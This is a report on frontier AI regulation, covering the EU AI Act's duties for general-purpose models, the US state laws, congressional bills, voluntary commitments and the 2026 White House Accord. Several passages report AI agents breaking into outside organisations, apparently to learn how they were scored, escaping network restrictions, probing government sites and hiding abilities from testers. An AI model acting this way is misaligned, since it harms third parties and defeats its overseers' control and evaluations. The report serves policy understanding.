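# Laws on Frontier AI Models: Which Governments Have Promised or Passed Them, and What They Cover

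## What is a frontier model, and what can a law require of its developer?

Frontier AI laws place duties on the companies that train the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models. Most technology rules cover finished products, such as medical devices or credit-scoring programs, but frontier AI laws apply earlier, to the developer of the underlying model, sometimes before anyone has decided what to build with it. The European Union (EU) included such duties in its AI Act, adopted in 2024. California, New York and Illinois have since passed narrower statutes. Other governments have promised laws but not passed them, or have dropped their plans.

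### Models, developers and deployers

According to *Data-Centric AI Governance* (2024), researchers at Stanford University introduced the term "foundation model" in 2021. They meant any model that learns from broad data and can be adapted to many tasks. This includes a model that translates, writes software and summarises case notes, but not a program that only reads number plates. The EU's legal term for roughly the same thing is "general-purpose AI model", which the European Commission's *Article 3* defines as a model that shows "significant generality", competently performs a wide range of distinct tasks and can be built into a variety of other systems. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023) treats the two terms as near synonyms, with "foundation" emphasising the other software that rests on the model and "general-purpose" emphasising the breadth of what the model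 can do.

A frontier model commonly means a foundation model at or near the highest capability that developers have reached so far, but the term originally had a different meaning. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung et al., 2023) used it for highly capable foundation models that could have capabilities dangerous enough to severely threaten public safety. The definition in the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which companies signed at the 2024 Seoul summit, leaves out danger and covers models that match or exceed the most advanced models of their day. *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026) compares these definitions and concludes that there is still no agreed one.

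The difference matters for lawmakers because a leading model can be harmless, while an older design that a small firm has reproduced cheaply might still help someone make a weapon. In the findings of Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, California's legislature acknowledged that models from smaller companies or from behind the frontier may one day pose catastrophic risk and require further legislation (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Which models count as dangerous can also change over time. Anderljung and colleagues point out that better defences in society can make a model no longer dangerous, and that more efficient algorithms let developers reach the same capabilities with less computing. Lawmakers still need a workable test, and they have mostly settled on the amount of computation used in training.

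The developer is the company that trains the model. EU law calls it the "provider", a term that also covers a body that has someone else develop a model and then markets it under its own name. Under the EU Act, the "deployer" is the customer, a company or public body, such as a bank or a ministry, that uses an AI system in its own work. Under SB 53, however, the developer "deploys" a model by making it available to a third party.

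### One model from training to product

Lawmakers can impose duties on a company as soon as it starts to train a new model. During training, an algorithm adjusts the model's weights, a vast set of numbers that determine how the model turns inputs into outputs. SB 53 counts anyone who has begun to train a large enough model as a frontier developer, even if the training isn't complete. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US Congress, uses the same starting point, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office. Under SB 53, such a developer must already give its staff whistleblower protection, though it has no release to report on yet.

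When training ends, the company's own staff usually get the model first, to test it and use it in the company's software work and research. A law that applies only from release does not cover this period. The EU definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. But Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on GPAI providers* explains that a developer that builds the model into its own product and offers that product has legally placed the model on the market too.

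Harm can occur before a model is released. In July 2026, an autonomous agent built on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an internal OpenAI evaluation that involved an unreleased model. Two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the breach, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the bill covers systems offered to third parties and excludes incidents inside structured testing. It would therefore probably not have covered the Hugging Face breach. SB 53 does cover internal use, but only lightly. Large developers must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from that use, by default every three months.

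Release is the easiest moment to regulate, since it is public and has a date. The EU's duties depend on "placing on the market", meaning the first time a company makes the model available there, and SB 53 requires a transparency report no later than the release. The form of release also matters, because a company can cut off access if something goes wrong when it keeps the weights on its own servers, but cannot get them back once it has published them for anyone to download (an "open-weight" release). The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists stronger safeguards for irreversible release among ten gaps in the United Kingdom's arrangements.

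Next, a second company builds a product on the model, such as an assistant for insurance claims. It adds an interface, which makes the product an AI system, because the European Commission treats an interface as a component of a system. An insurer then buys the assistant and becomes its deployer. According to CMS's *General-purpose AI models*, both the model's maker and the product's maker may have duties under EU law. The insurer has no specific duties for the model, according to Callaghan Innovation's *EU AI Policy Fact Sheet 5 General purpose AI*, a guide for New Zealand exporters. If the developer later changes the model substantially, SB 53 requires a new report. If another company makes the change, EU law may in some cases treat that company as the provider of the modified model.

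### The kinds of duty

Laws and bills on frontier models combine eight main duties.

| Duty | How it works |
|---|---|
| Notify the state | The developer files a statement with a public agency and keeps it current. |
| Publish a safety framework | The developer writes and posts a plan for finding and limiting the severe risks of its models, and must then follow it. |
| Test before release | The developer, an outside body or the government checks the model for dangerous capabilities before customers get access. |
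| Report incidents | The developer tells a public agency about a serious accident or loss of control within a fixed number of hours or days. |
| Admit outside auditors | An independent firm inspects the developer's records and reports whether the developer has kept the rules. |
| Protect whistleblowers | The developer may not silence or punish employees who report dangers or violations. |
| Obtain a licence | The developer may not release a model, or in some proposals operate at all, until a public authority approves. |
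| Obey an order to stop | A public authority can order the developer to hold back, slow down or shut off a model. |

The American states have mostly required developers to inform officials and the public, while leaving the decision to release a model with the company. The same kind of duty can vary a good deal between states. California allows 15 days for an incident report and Illinois allows 72 hours, though both shorten this to 24 hours when lives are at immediate risk. A duty to notify can also come close to a permit requirement. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in a version that predates the governor's signature, would bar a large developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file.

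The safety framework is an unusual rule because the company writes the standard by which the state will judge it. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for breaking its own framework. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) supports this arrangement, since the companies hold much of the technical expertise, but only if public bodies can check the companies' claims. Without such checks, a vague framework carries the least legal risk for a company because it is hard to break. Audits help only in part. The Illinois auditor must establish whether the developer has complied with the act, which is a narrower question than whether its safety measures are good enough. Auditors are also scarce. An earlier draft of SB 53 delayed annual audits until 2030 to let the auditing industry grow, according to a California State Assembly analysis, and the final act does not require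 audits.

Members of Congress disagree about who should run the tests. Representative Josh Gottheimer argues that outside organisations lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. His American AI Security Act would give the National Security Agency 30 days, and if necessary 30 more, to examine a model before release. If the government missed the deadline, the company could release the model. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) describe two rival designs in *The strongest AI bills yet*. The draft SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside the companies to test models even before internal use. The MONITOR Act would rely on independent verification organisations and require approval before each release.

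A government can also approve models without a statute. An executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary scheme for early government access and expressly ruled out compulsory licensing. According to the Center for American Progress, OpenAI later that summer restricted its GPT-5.6 model to a limited preview at the government's request. Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had given the "green light" for a broad launch. A licensing statute would differ more in its terms than in its immediate result, because it could set the grounds for refusal and how long officials may take to decide.

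### From a promise to a working rule

Governments usually begin with an announcement, which is not legally binding. In 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, British Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for international agreement on four guardrails for AI and asked companies to be transparent. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that his government is prioritising such an agreement over a domestic law.

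The next stage is a draft, which sponsors circulate before asking a legislature to act. Drafts can leave the hardest questions open. Representative Pramila Jayapal's proposed National AI Charter Act would require every AI company to hold a public charter but does not define "AI company", as Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) points out. A draft becomes a bill when a member formally introduces it, and the bill may then wait in committee indefinitely. It becomes a statute once the legislature passes it and, in the American system, the president or governor signs it or the legislature overrides a veto. SB 53 took less than nine months from introduction on 7 January 2025 to signature on 29 September, according to the dates in FastDemocracy's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025).

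A law binds companies only once it takes effect. New York enacted its RAISE Act on 19 December 2025, but the act takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Deschamps Marquis, 2026, *New York Enacts A New AI Transparency Law*). Parts of a law can also start to apply at different times. The governor of Illinois signed that state's act on 6 July 2026 and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the duties to publish a framework and hire auditors begin a year later (National Law Review, *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*).

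Enforcing a law requires an official with the power to act and a way to receive information. Under SB 53, only California's Attorney General can sue for the civil penalties. The act took effect on 1 January 2026, but early that year Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence* reported that the state had not released its official system for incident reports and was offering contact details in the meantime.

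Delay is a greater danger where the legislature leaves the substance of a law to later regulations. If a statute orders developers to meet "minimum requirements" that an agency has yet to write, no court can enforce them until the agency writes them. The FRONTIER Act would depend on such rules. *The Frontier Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the LessWrong forum, points out that the bill leaves a new Under Secretary of Commerce to set the minimum content of safety frameworks, license the verification organisations and decide what counts as a "substantial modification". A single line in the definitions creates the office. If the Secretary of Commerce appointed nobody, or the office had no staff, those parts of the act would have no effect even after it became law.

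Lawmakers can guard against this by writing deadlines into the statute, as the AI Kill Switch Act does with its 90 days for rules, although an agency can miss a deadline. They can also put the numbers and duties in the statute, as California did, but this makes them harder to change. According to the California State Assembly, the legislature removed a power to adjust by regulation which developers SB 53 covers and substituted yearly recommendations from the Department of Technology, so any change now needs a new act. The EU left much of the detail until later and nearly ran out of time. According to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union*, the Commission published its code of practice for general-purpose models on 10 July 2025 and its guidelines on who must comply on 18 July, and the duties began to apply on 2 August.

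As of early December 2026, the European Union, South Korea and California have laws in force, as does China if its rules on public AI services count. New York and Illinois have passed laws that are not yet in force. The United Kingdom has promised a law and members of the US Congress have proposed several, but neither country's legislature has passed one. Canada and Australia have dropped earlier plans.

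## Why are governments moving from voluntary promises to law?

Governments first tried to manage frontier AI by asking companies for promises. The Biden White House collected the first major set in July 2023 from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple signed in July 2024. Even then, the promises looked like a temporary step before law, since the companies said they intended to keep them until regulations on the same issues came into force.

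### What the companies promised and what they did

The White House text contained eight commitments. The companies promised to have their own staff and outsiders attack their models to find dangerous abilities ("red-teaming"), share information about risks with each other and with governments, guard unreleased model weights against theft, and reward outsiders who reported security flaws. They also promised to develop ways to mark AI-generated content, publish reports on what their models could and could not do, and support research on risks to society and on problems such as climate change. The July version covered only models more powerful than any then on the market, so a company could sign without changing its existing products. In September the White House changed this to models more powerful than the signing company's own most advanced one.

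In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang and colleagues scored all 16 signatories. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had a programme for detecting insider threats, and answered them using what each company had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83% and Apple lowest with 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, had the six highest scores, all at least 60%. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 companies scored zero.

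These scores measure what companies disclosed more than what they did. A company got a zero whenever the researchers found no public evidence, and companies have good reason not to describe their defences against theft. Some signatories also develop few models of their own, so they have little to guard. But the difficulty of scoring companies is a weakness of the voluntary promises. Nobody had to report on progress, and two years later outsiders still could not tell which actions companies had taken because of the promises and which they would have taken anyway.

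International promises followed in November 2023, when the EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration at Bletchley Park in England that the most capable models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. They agreed to cooperate on the problem but took on no specific duties. The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 16 companies signed at the Seoul summit in May 2024, were more concrete. Each company promised to publish a safety framework defining when a model's risks would become intolerable, and not to develop or release a model if it could not keep the risks below that point. This was close to a licensing rule, except that each company set its own limit, measured its own models against it and decided what to do about the result.

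### Biden's order and the turn away from safety

President Biden's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, of 30 October 2023, mainly instructed federal agencies, but it also placed one binding duty on developers. Anyone training a model with more than 10^26 FLOP (floating-point operations, the arithmetic steps used to measure training compute) had to tell the government, describe how they were protecting the model's weights and hand over their red-teaming results. Biden did not need a new statute from Congress because he relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president demand information from industry.

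For the same reason, President Trump did not need Congress to revoke the order, and he did so on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The administration's *2025 AI Action Plan* later said that Biden's order had "foreshadowed an onerous regulatory regime". The voluntary commitments of 2023 survived, as Wang and colleagues point out, so they outlasted the only federal rule. An executive order is therefore a poor test of whether binding rules work, because a president can withdraw it almost as easily as a company can drop a promise.

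Three weeks later, governments met again in Paris. The Bletchley meeting had been called the AI Safety Summit, but the French hosts named theirs the AI Action Summit and devoted much of it to investment and jobs. US Vice President JD Vance told the delegates that he had come to talk about AI opportunity rather than AI safety, and warned that too much regulation could kill the industry. The United States declined to sign the closing statement. The United Kingdom also declined, but its objection was that the statement should have been clearer about global governance and said more about national security.

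### What revived the demand for law in 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, a safety framework first published in 2023, and removed its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic had presented itself as the most cautious of the leading developers, so the change showed how much competition could weaken even a sincere promise. It is weaker evidence that a statute would have made the company keep its pledge, because California's SB 53 was already in force and allows a developer to change its framework as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons.

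In June, the Trump administration partly reversed course with the order on voluntary early access to new models. PPC Land (2026) described the order as a revival of the safety review that Trump had abolished 17 months earlier. According to Newsday, Democratic Senator Mark Warner welcomed the policy but complained that the administration had "belatedly discovered the need to redo something it hastily dismantled".

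Then the companies lost control of some of their own agents, AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found in August that about 700 of some 1,200 OpenAI agents had joined the July attack on Hugging Face, apparently to learn how they were being scored in their evaluation. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April, Anadolu Agency reported. In September, according to the Press Trust of India, OpenAI stopped a training run after an agent got past network restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI's agents had also probed US government websites over the summer.

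Pressure also came from inside the companies. Employees published an open letter in July, and a researcher, Jacob Coxon, publicly resigned from Anthropic in September. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto credits the resignation with bringing safety concerns into the mainstream.

Days later, Anthropic's chief executive called for the whole industry to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that AI systems have begun to speed up the development of their successors, which could outrun people's ability to understand and control them. He also cites the Hugging Face attack. He accepts that it hurt nobody and did little economic damage, but he worries that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Others in the industry do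 not share this worry.

Amodei proposes three steps. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators permanent access, much like an employee's, so that they could check training as well as finished models. He compares these evaluators to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress. Third, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step and asked governments to require it of the other companies.

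Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported the proposal, according to Alberto, and Altman promised to admit evaluators too. Trump refused to slow down. The *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, called the plan an attempt to preserve an American monopoly. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that a commercial race makes the dangers worse, but objects to letting the industry police itself. He notes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when its chief executive proposed slowing down. The proposal may still be right, but this conflict of interest is a reason to have somebody else set the pace.

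By November, Amodei (2026) was asking for a law. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* proposes that it cover risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, limits on how far AI may improve itself, and a slower pace at the frontier. It also reports that evaluators have started work at Anthropic. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz still calls Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate" and argues that a company that races to set a good example also draws others into the race.

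The EU, California, New York and Illinois passed their laws before the incidents, acting on risks they expected. The first three had legislated before 2026, and Illinois followed five days before the attack on Hugging Face began. The incidents gave the sponsors of later bills, such as the AI Kill Switch Act, an actual case to cite.

### The White House Accord

The White House answered with another set of promises. On 29 September 2026 Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being the term that Trump has ordered federal agencies to use for AI. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduces its four steps:

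1. Each company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release, especially in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. It also makes sure that they do not hack into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent auditor or evaluator carries out its own assessment.
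4. An independent committee of the board oversees the controls and receives the reports of the internal team and the outside auditor.

The Accord addresses one failing of the 2023 promises by requiring someone outside the company to examine its controls. But the auditor reports to the board, and none of the four steps requires the company to publish the findings. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the document names no common auditor or testing method, so each company can choose its own. The companies agreed only to meet regularly and work out standards.

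Nobody can enforce the Accord in court. Trump called it "morally binding", according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*, and the document says its steps may one day become law. The signatories were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the White House meeting but did not sign, although both companies had joined the 2023 commitments.

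CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies and the administration met again on 3 December to agree on dates. By 31 December the companies are to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce how they will put the controls in place. Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies "will aim" to have their board committees meet by then. The dates make it easier to see whether a company has kept its word, but the Accord contains no penalty for missing them.

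### Should the rules stay voluntary?

The most obvious argument for promises is that they are faster than laws. Amodei, quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, says that companies should set standards together while legislation is under way, because laws take time and AI is advancing very quickly. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. The Accord will take four months from signature to minimum standards, if the companies meet their deadlines, while SB 53 took just under a year from introduction to taking effect. The law was slower, but by less than his comparison suggests. A single company can act faster than either. OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model the day before the Accord, according to Associated Press' *Trump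 says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), though it could reverse that decision just as quickly.

Voluntary rules are also more flexible. Wang and colleagues, who criticize how the companies performed, accept that promises let companies try different methods, follow one approach across many countries and pursue goals other than minimizing legal risk. This flexibility matters because nobody yet knows which tests work best. But a law can keep some of it, as California's does by letting companies decide what their safety frameworks contain.

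Governments also rely on goodwill for access to models that the law might not let them demand. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), for example, tests frontier models by agreement with their developers. But a company or its home government can withhold that access. When the European Commission wanted to examine Anthropic's Mythos model in the spring of 2026, Anthropic said it needed permission from the US government, which opposed sharing the model widely with other governments, according to CNBC's sources, as cited by PPC Land. OpenAI had already let the Commission use a comparable model in May. The EU had an AI law throughout, so passing a law does not guarantee access either. The law must also give officials a right to see the model, and they need a way to enforce that right against a foreign company.

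The Trump administration's case against regulation is mostly about growth. In *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*, Robles (2026) reports that Vance praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Trump said that he would never "stifle" the technology and that the Department of Justice and the FBI already provided regulation. Both can investigate crimes, but usually only after the damage is done, and proponents of frontier AI laws are chiefly worried about irreversible damage.

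Voluntary promises are weakest where companies have to act together. A developer that slows down alone falls behind its rivals, so each has a reason to wait for the others. Wang and colleagues expect coordinated measures to fail more often when they are voluntary. Amodei acknowledges that some of the coordination he wants is "legally challenging" and will need government support. Competition law generally forbids rivals to agree to hold back their products, so even a slowdown that most companies favoured might need government help. Some companies do not favour one. Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta have played down the danger of runaway AI and said that each company should answer for the safety of its own products. Both signed the Accord, which lets each company set its own pace of development.

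## What does the European Union require of the most capable models?

Chapter V of the EU's AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, divides general-purpose AI models into two tiers. Every developer must document its model, respect copyright and publish a summary of its training data. Developers of the most capable models must also test them for large-scale dangers, reduce those dangers, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. No developer needs a licence to release a model, but since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to investigate and fine developers and tell them to withdraw a model.

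### Duties of every developer

The European Commission's *Article 53* lists four duties for developers of general-purpose models. A developer must keep technical documentation on how it trained and tested the model, and give it on request to national authorities or the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. It must tell companies that build products on the model what the model can and cannot do, in enough detail for them to meet their own duties under the Act. It must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including recognising when rights holders have opted out of data mining. It must also publish a summary of the content it used for training, following the AI Office's template, and this is the only one of these documents that has to be public.

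Developers who release a model under a free and open-source licence, and publish its weights and architecture, do not have to prepare either set of documentation. They still need the copyright policy and the training summary, and they lose the exemption if the model has systemic risk. Article 54 of the European Parliament and Council's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) also requires developers from outside the EU to appoint a representative inside it whom officials can contact.

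### How a model enters the higher tier

The Act defines systemic risk as a risk specific to the most capable general-purpose models that has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread at scale. The impact may come from a model's reach or from harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. A model enters the higher tier if it has "high-impact capabilities" or if the Commission designates it using the criteria in Annex XIII. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP of compute.

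The European Commission's *Article 52* requires a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the capability condition, or of learning that it will. Because companies plan their computing budgets in advance, the deadline can pass before training ends. The developer may argue in its notification that, exceptionally, the model poses no systemic risk despite meeting the condition. The developer must prove this, and if its arguments fail, the model stays in the higher tier.

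If a company does not notify the Commission that its model poses systemic risk, the Commission can designate it as such once it finds out. It can also act on an alert from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts that advises the AI Office. A company that disagrees with a designation must wait six months before asking for a reassessment, and must give new reasons. The Commission must publish a list of the models with systemic risk and keep it current.

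### The additional duties

Developers in this tier have four more duties, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*:

1. They evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, or red-teaming.
2. They assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level that may come from the model's development, release or use.
3. They record serious incidents and report them to the AI Office "without undue delay", along with possible remedies.
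4. They keep the model and its physical infrastructure adequately secure.

The article does not define "adequate" security, set a number of days for reporting an incident, or specify how much risk is too much. The legislators left these details to the voluntary code of practice of July 2025.

### The Safety and Security chapter, step by step

The code has three chapters. According to the European Commission, the transparency and copyright chapters help any developer comply with Article 53, while the Safety and Security chapter is relevant only to the small number of developers in the higher tier. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, described that chapter as the clearest account so far of how the EU expects frontier developers to test and secure their models. Independent experts drafted the chapter, which divides this work into ten commitments (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues,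 2025, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*).

A company starts with a safety framework. The law firm Kennedys explains that this must cover models still in development as well as those on the market. In the framework, the company sets out when it will run quick tests, for example whenever training has used a certain amount of compute. It also estimates when it will have a model that reaches a higher level of risk than any it has now. The company must complete the full assessment before releasing a model.

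The company identifies and lists the systemic risks its model could pose. The list must include four: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, loss of human control over the model, cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation of people. The company must also consider other dangers, such as threats to fundamental rights, and decide whether they are systemic. It then writes scenarios for how each harm could come about.

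To analyse the risks, the company gathers outside evidence, tests the model, and estimates how likely and severe each harm would be. The tests can include sets of questions, red-teaming, and experiments that measure how much the model helps people with a dangerous task. Testers must try to bring out everything the model can do, as a determined attacker would, and must allow for the possibility that the model hides its abilities during a test. The company must also use independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to one that has already proved safe or the company cannot find anyone qualified. The second exception could apply often while qualified evaluators are scarce.

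For each compulsory risk, the company defines measurable levels based on what a model can do, such as whether it can break into a well-defended network without help. At least one level must be beyond what the current model has reached. The company then decides which risks are acceptable, with a safety margin for errors in its tests. If a risk is unacceptable, the company must reduce it before going ahead, and may have to restrict or withdraw the model. Companies made a similar promise at Seoul in 2024, and they still choose the limit themselves, but a regulator now reads their reasons and can challenge them.

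Companies can mitigate these risks by removing dangerous material from the training data, teaching the model to refuse certain requests, filtering its inputs and outputs, or releasing it in stages. They must also protect the model's weights from outside thieves and insiders. The security commitment does not apply to a model less capable than one anyone can already download, since a thief would gain little by stealing it.

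By the time it releases a model, a company sends the AI Office a Model Report with its test results and its reasons for accepting the remaining risk. A company acting in good faith can file an interim report and deliver the full one up to 15 working days later. Companies submit these documents through a secure platform called EU SEND, according to the European Commission. They must publish a summary only if doing so helps assess or reduce systemic risk, so outsiders may learn less than they do under California's SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their frameworks.

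The code also replaces "without undue delay" with actual deadlines for serious incidents. Samwald and colleagues allow:

| Incident | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the weights | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

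The reporting period starts when the company learns that its model was, or may have been, involved. A company with poor monitoring can therefore report an attack weeks after it happened and still meet the deadline.

### Who signed, and what signing changes

*Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the code's signatories. Elon Musk's AI company signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta refused to sign any part of the code. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said in July 2025 that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act.

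Meta must still meet the duties in the Act, even though it refused to sign the code. A signatory can point to the code to prove that it complies, while a company that has not signed must show the Commission that it complies by other adequate means. Musk's company can rely on the code for safety but must show other adequate means for transparency and copyright.

Signing the code doesn't give a company immunity either. Only a European harmonised standard, a technical standard written at the Commission's request, would create a legal presumption that a company complies. The code is meant to serve until one exists. The Commission must take a company's commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine, which could help a signatory that has mostly kept to them.

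### The calendar and the Omnibus

| Date | What changes for general-purpose models |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | The duties in Chapter V begin to apply. |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission gains its powers to investigate, order measures and fine. |
| 2 August 2027 | Models released before 2 August 2025 must comply. |

The AI Office spent the first year in what the European Commission calls technical compliance dialogues, in which developers explained their practices and officials suggested improvements. The Commission still prefers to start with these talks and keeps its formal powers for cases where they fall short. *Overview of the Code of Practice*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, sets out the extra time for older models. That extra time matters less every month, because companies have replaced most of the models that were at the frontier in mid-2025.

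The Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments in force since 27 July 2026, postponed other parts of the Act. The rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, now apply from 2 December 2027 for most systems and from 2 August 2028 for those inside regulated products (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026). From 2 December 2026, the Omnibus also bans systems that generate non-consensual sexual images or child sexual abuse material.

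The Omnibus did not postpone the duties of model developers. The European Commission's consolidated text marks the Omnibus's amendments, and there are none in the articles on basic duties, notification or fines. When the Commission proposed the Omnibus, it argued that the high-risk rules needed more time because technical standards were late. That argument was weaker for models, whose developers had been able to use the code since July 2025.

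The Omnibus extended the AI Office's authority over products. The office now supervises AI systems that a company builds on its own model, such as a developer's chatbot, as well as AI inside the largest online platforms and search engines. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that for these systems, officials can inspect a company's premises and interview people. The Act's provisions on models do not include these powers, even though the same company may train the model and sell the product.

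### What the Commission can do

Only the Commission can enforce Chapter V. It usually starts by asking for documents. Under Article 91, a request must state its legal basis and purpose, set a deadline and warn of the fines for incorrect or misleading answers. The scientific panel can ask the Commission to make such a request.

Article 92 lets officials evaluate the model if the answers are insufficient or if they want to investigate a systemic risk directly. They can demand access to the model, including its source code, through a programming interface or other technical means, and can hire independent experts to run the tests. The Commission did not yet have this power when it sought access to Anthropic's Mythos model in the spring of 2026. A company that refuses access now risks a fine, and the Act makes no exception for a company whose home government objects.

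*Article 93* lets the European Commission request that a company comply with its basic duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission can request that a company reduce a systemic risk only after it has evaluated the model and found "serious and substantiated concern". It can request a restriction or recall without such a finding, as long as the measure is necessary and appropriate. If a company offers commitments of its own, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter.

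A company that ignores a request to take one of these measures can be fined. The European Commission's *Article 101* sets the maximum at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission has to show that the company acted intentionally or negligently, and must give it a chance to respond before deciding. The Court of Justice of the European Union can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

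Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam told Help Net Security, in *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026), that he expects more corrective orders than large fines in the first year, and that an order to stop using a system could hurt a company more than a fine. He was speaking about AI systems, but the point is at least as true of a large developer's main model, because thousands of other products may depend on it.

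The AI Office has also opened channels for tips. Employees and contractors of model developers can report violations and answer follow-up questions anonymously. Companies that build on a model can file a formal complaint against its developer. The public has a general complaints tool, but it does not cover the duties of model developers.

### The first use of these powers

The AI Office sent its first formal requests within a month. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents developers and was in a position to know, dates them to 24 August 2026 in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, but Mondaq gives 29 August. One set went to more than 30 companies that had not published a summary of their training data or taken part in the informal dialogues. The office asked them for the summaries and for details of how they followed copyright law.

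In the other set, which concerned safety, the Commission asked developers of some of the most advanced models how they protected their models, whether independent outsiders evaluated the models and how they monitored use after release. The Commission did not name the developers.

Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told reporters on 11 September that the companies had to "get their house in order" and that the Commission could recall a model in extreme cases. According to Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026), the Commission had never before publicly raised a recall in connection with actual incidents. The Commission is also building its own secure test environments so that it need not rely only on what developers report, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026).

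The investigation then centred on OpenAI and Anthropic, whose agents had broken into other organisations' systems. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026), citing a Euronews report, says both companies had handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said on 9 October that the office wanted to know, among other things, whether developers ran their models in environments the models could not break out of.

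In a further round of questions in November, the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, which had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* reports that the answers arrived on 24 November.

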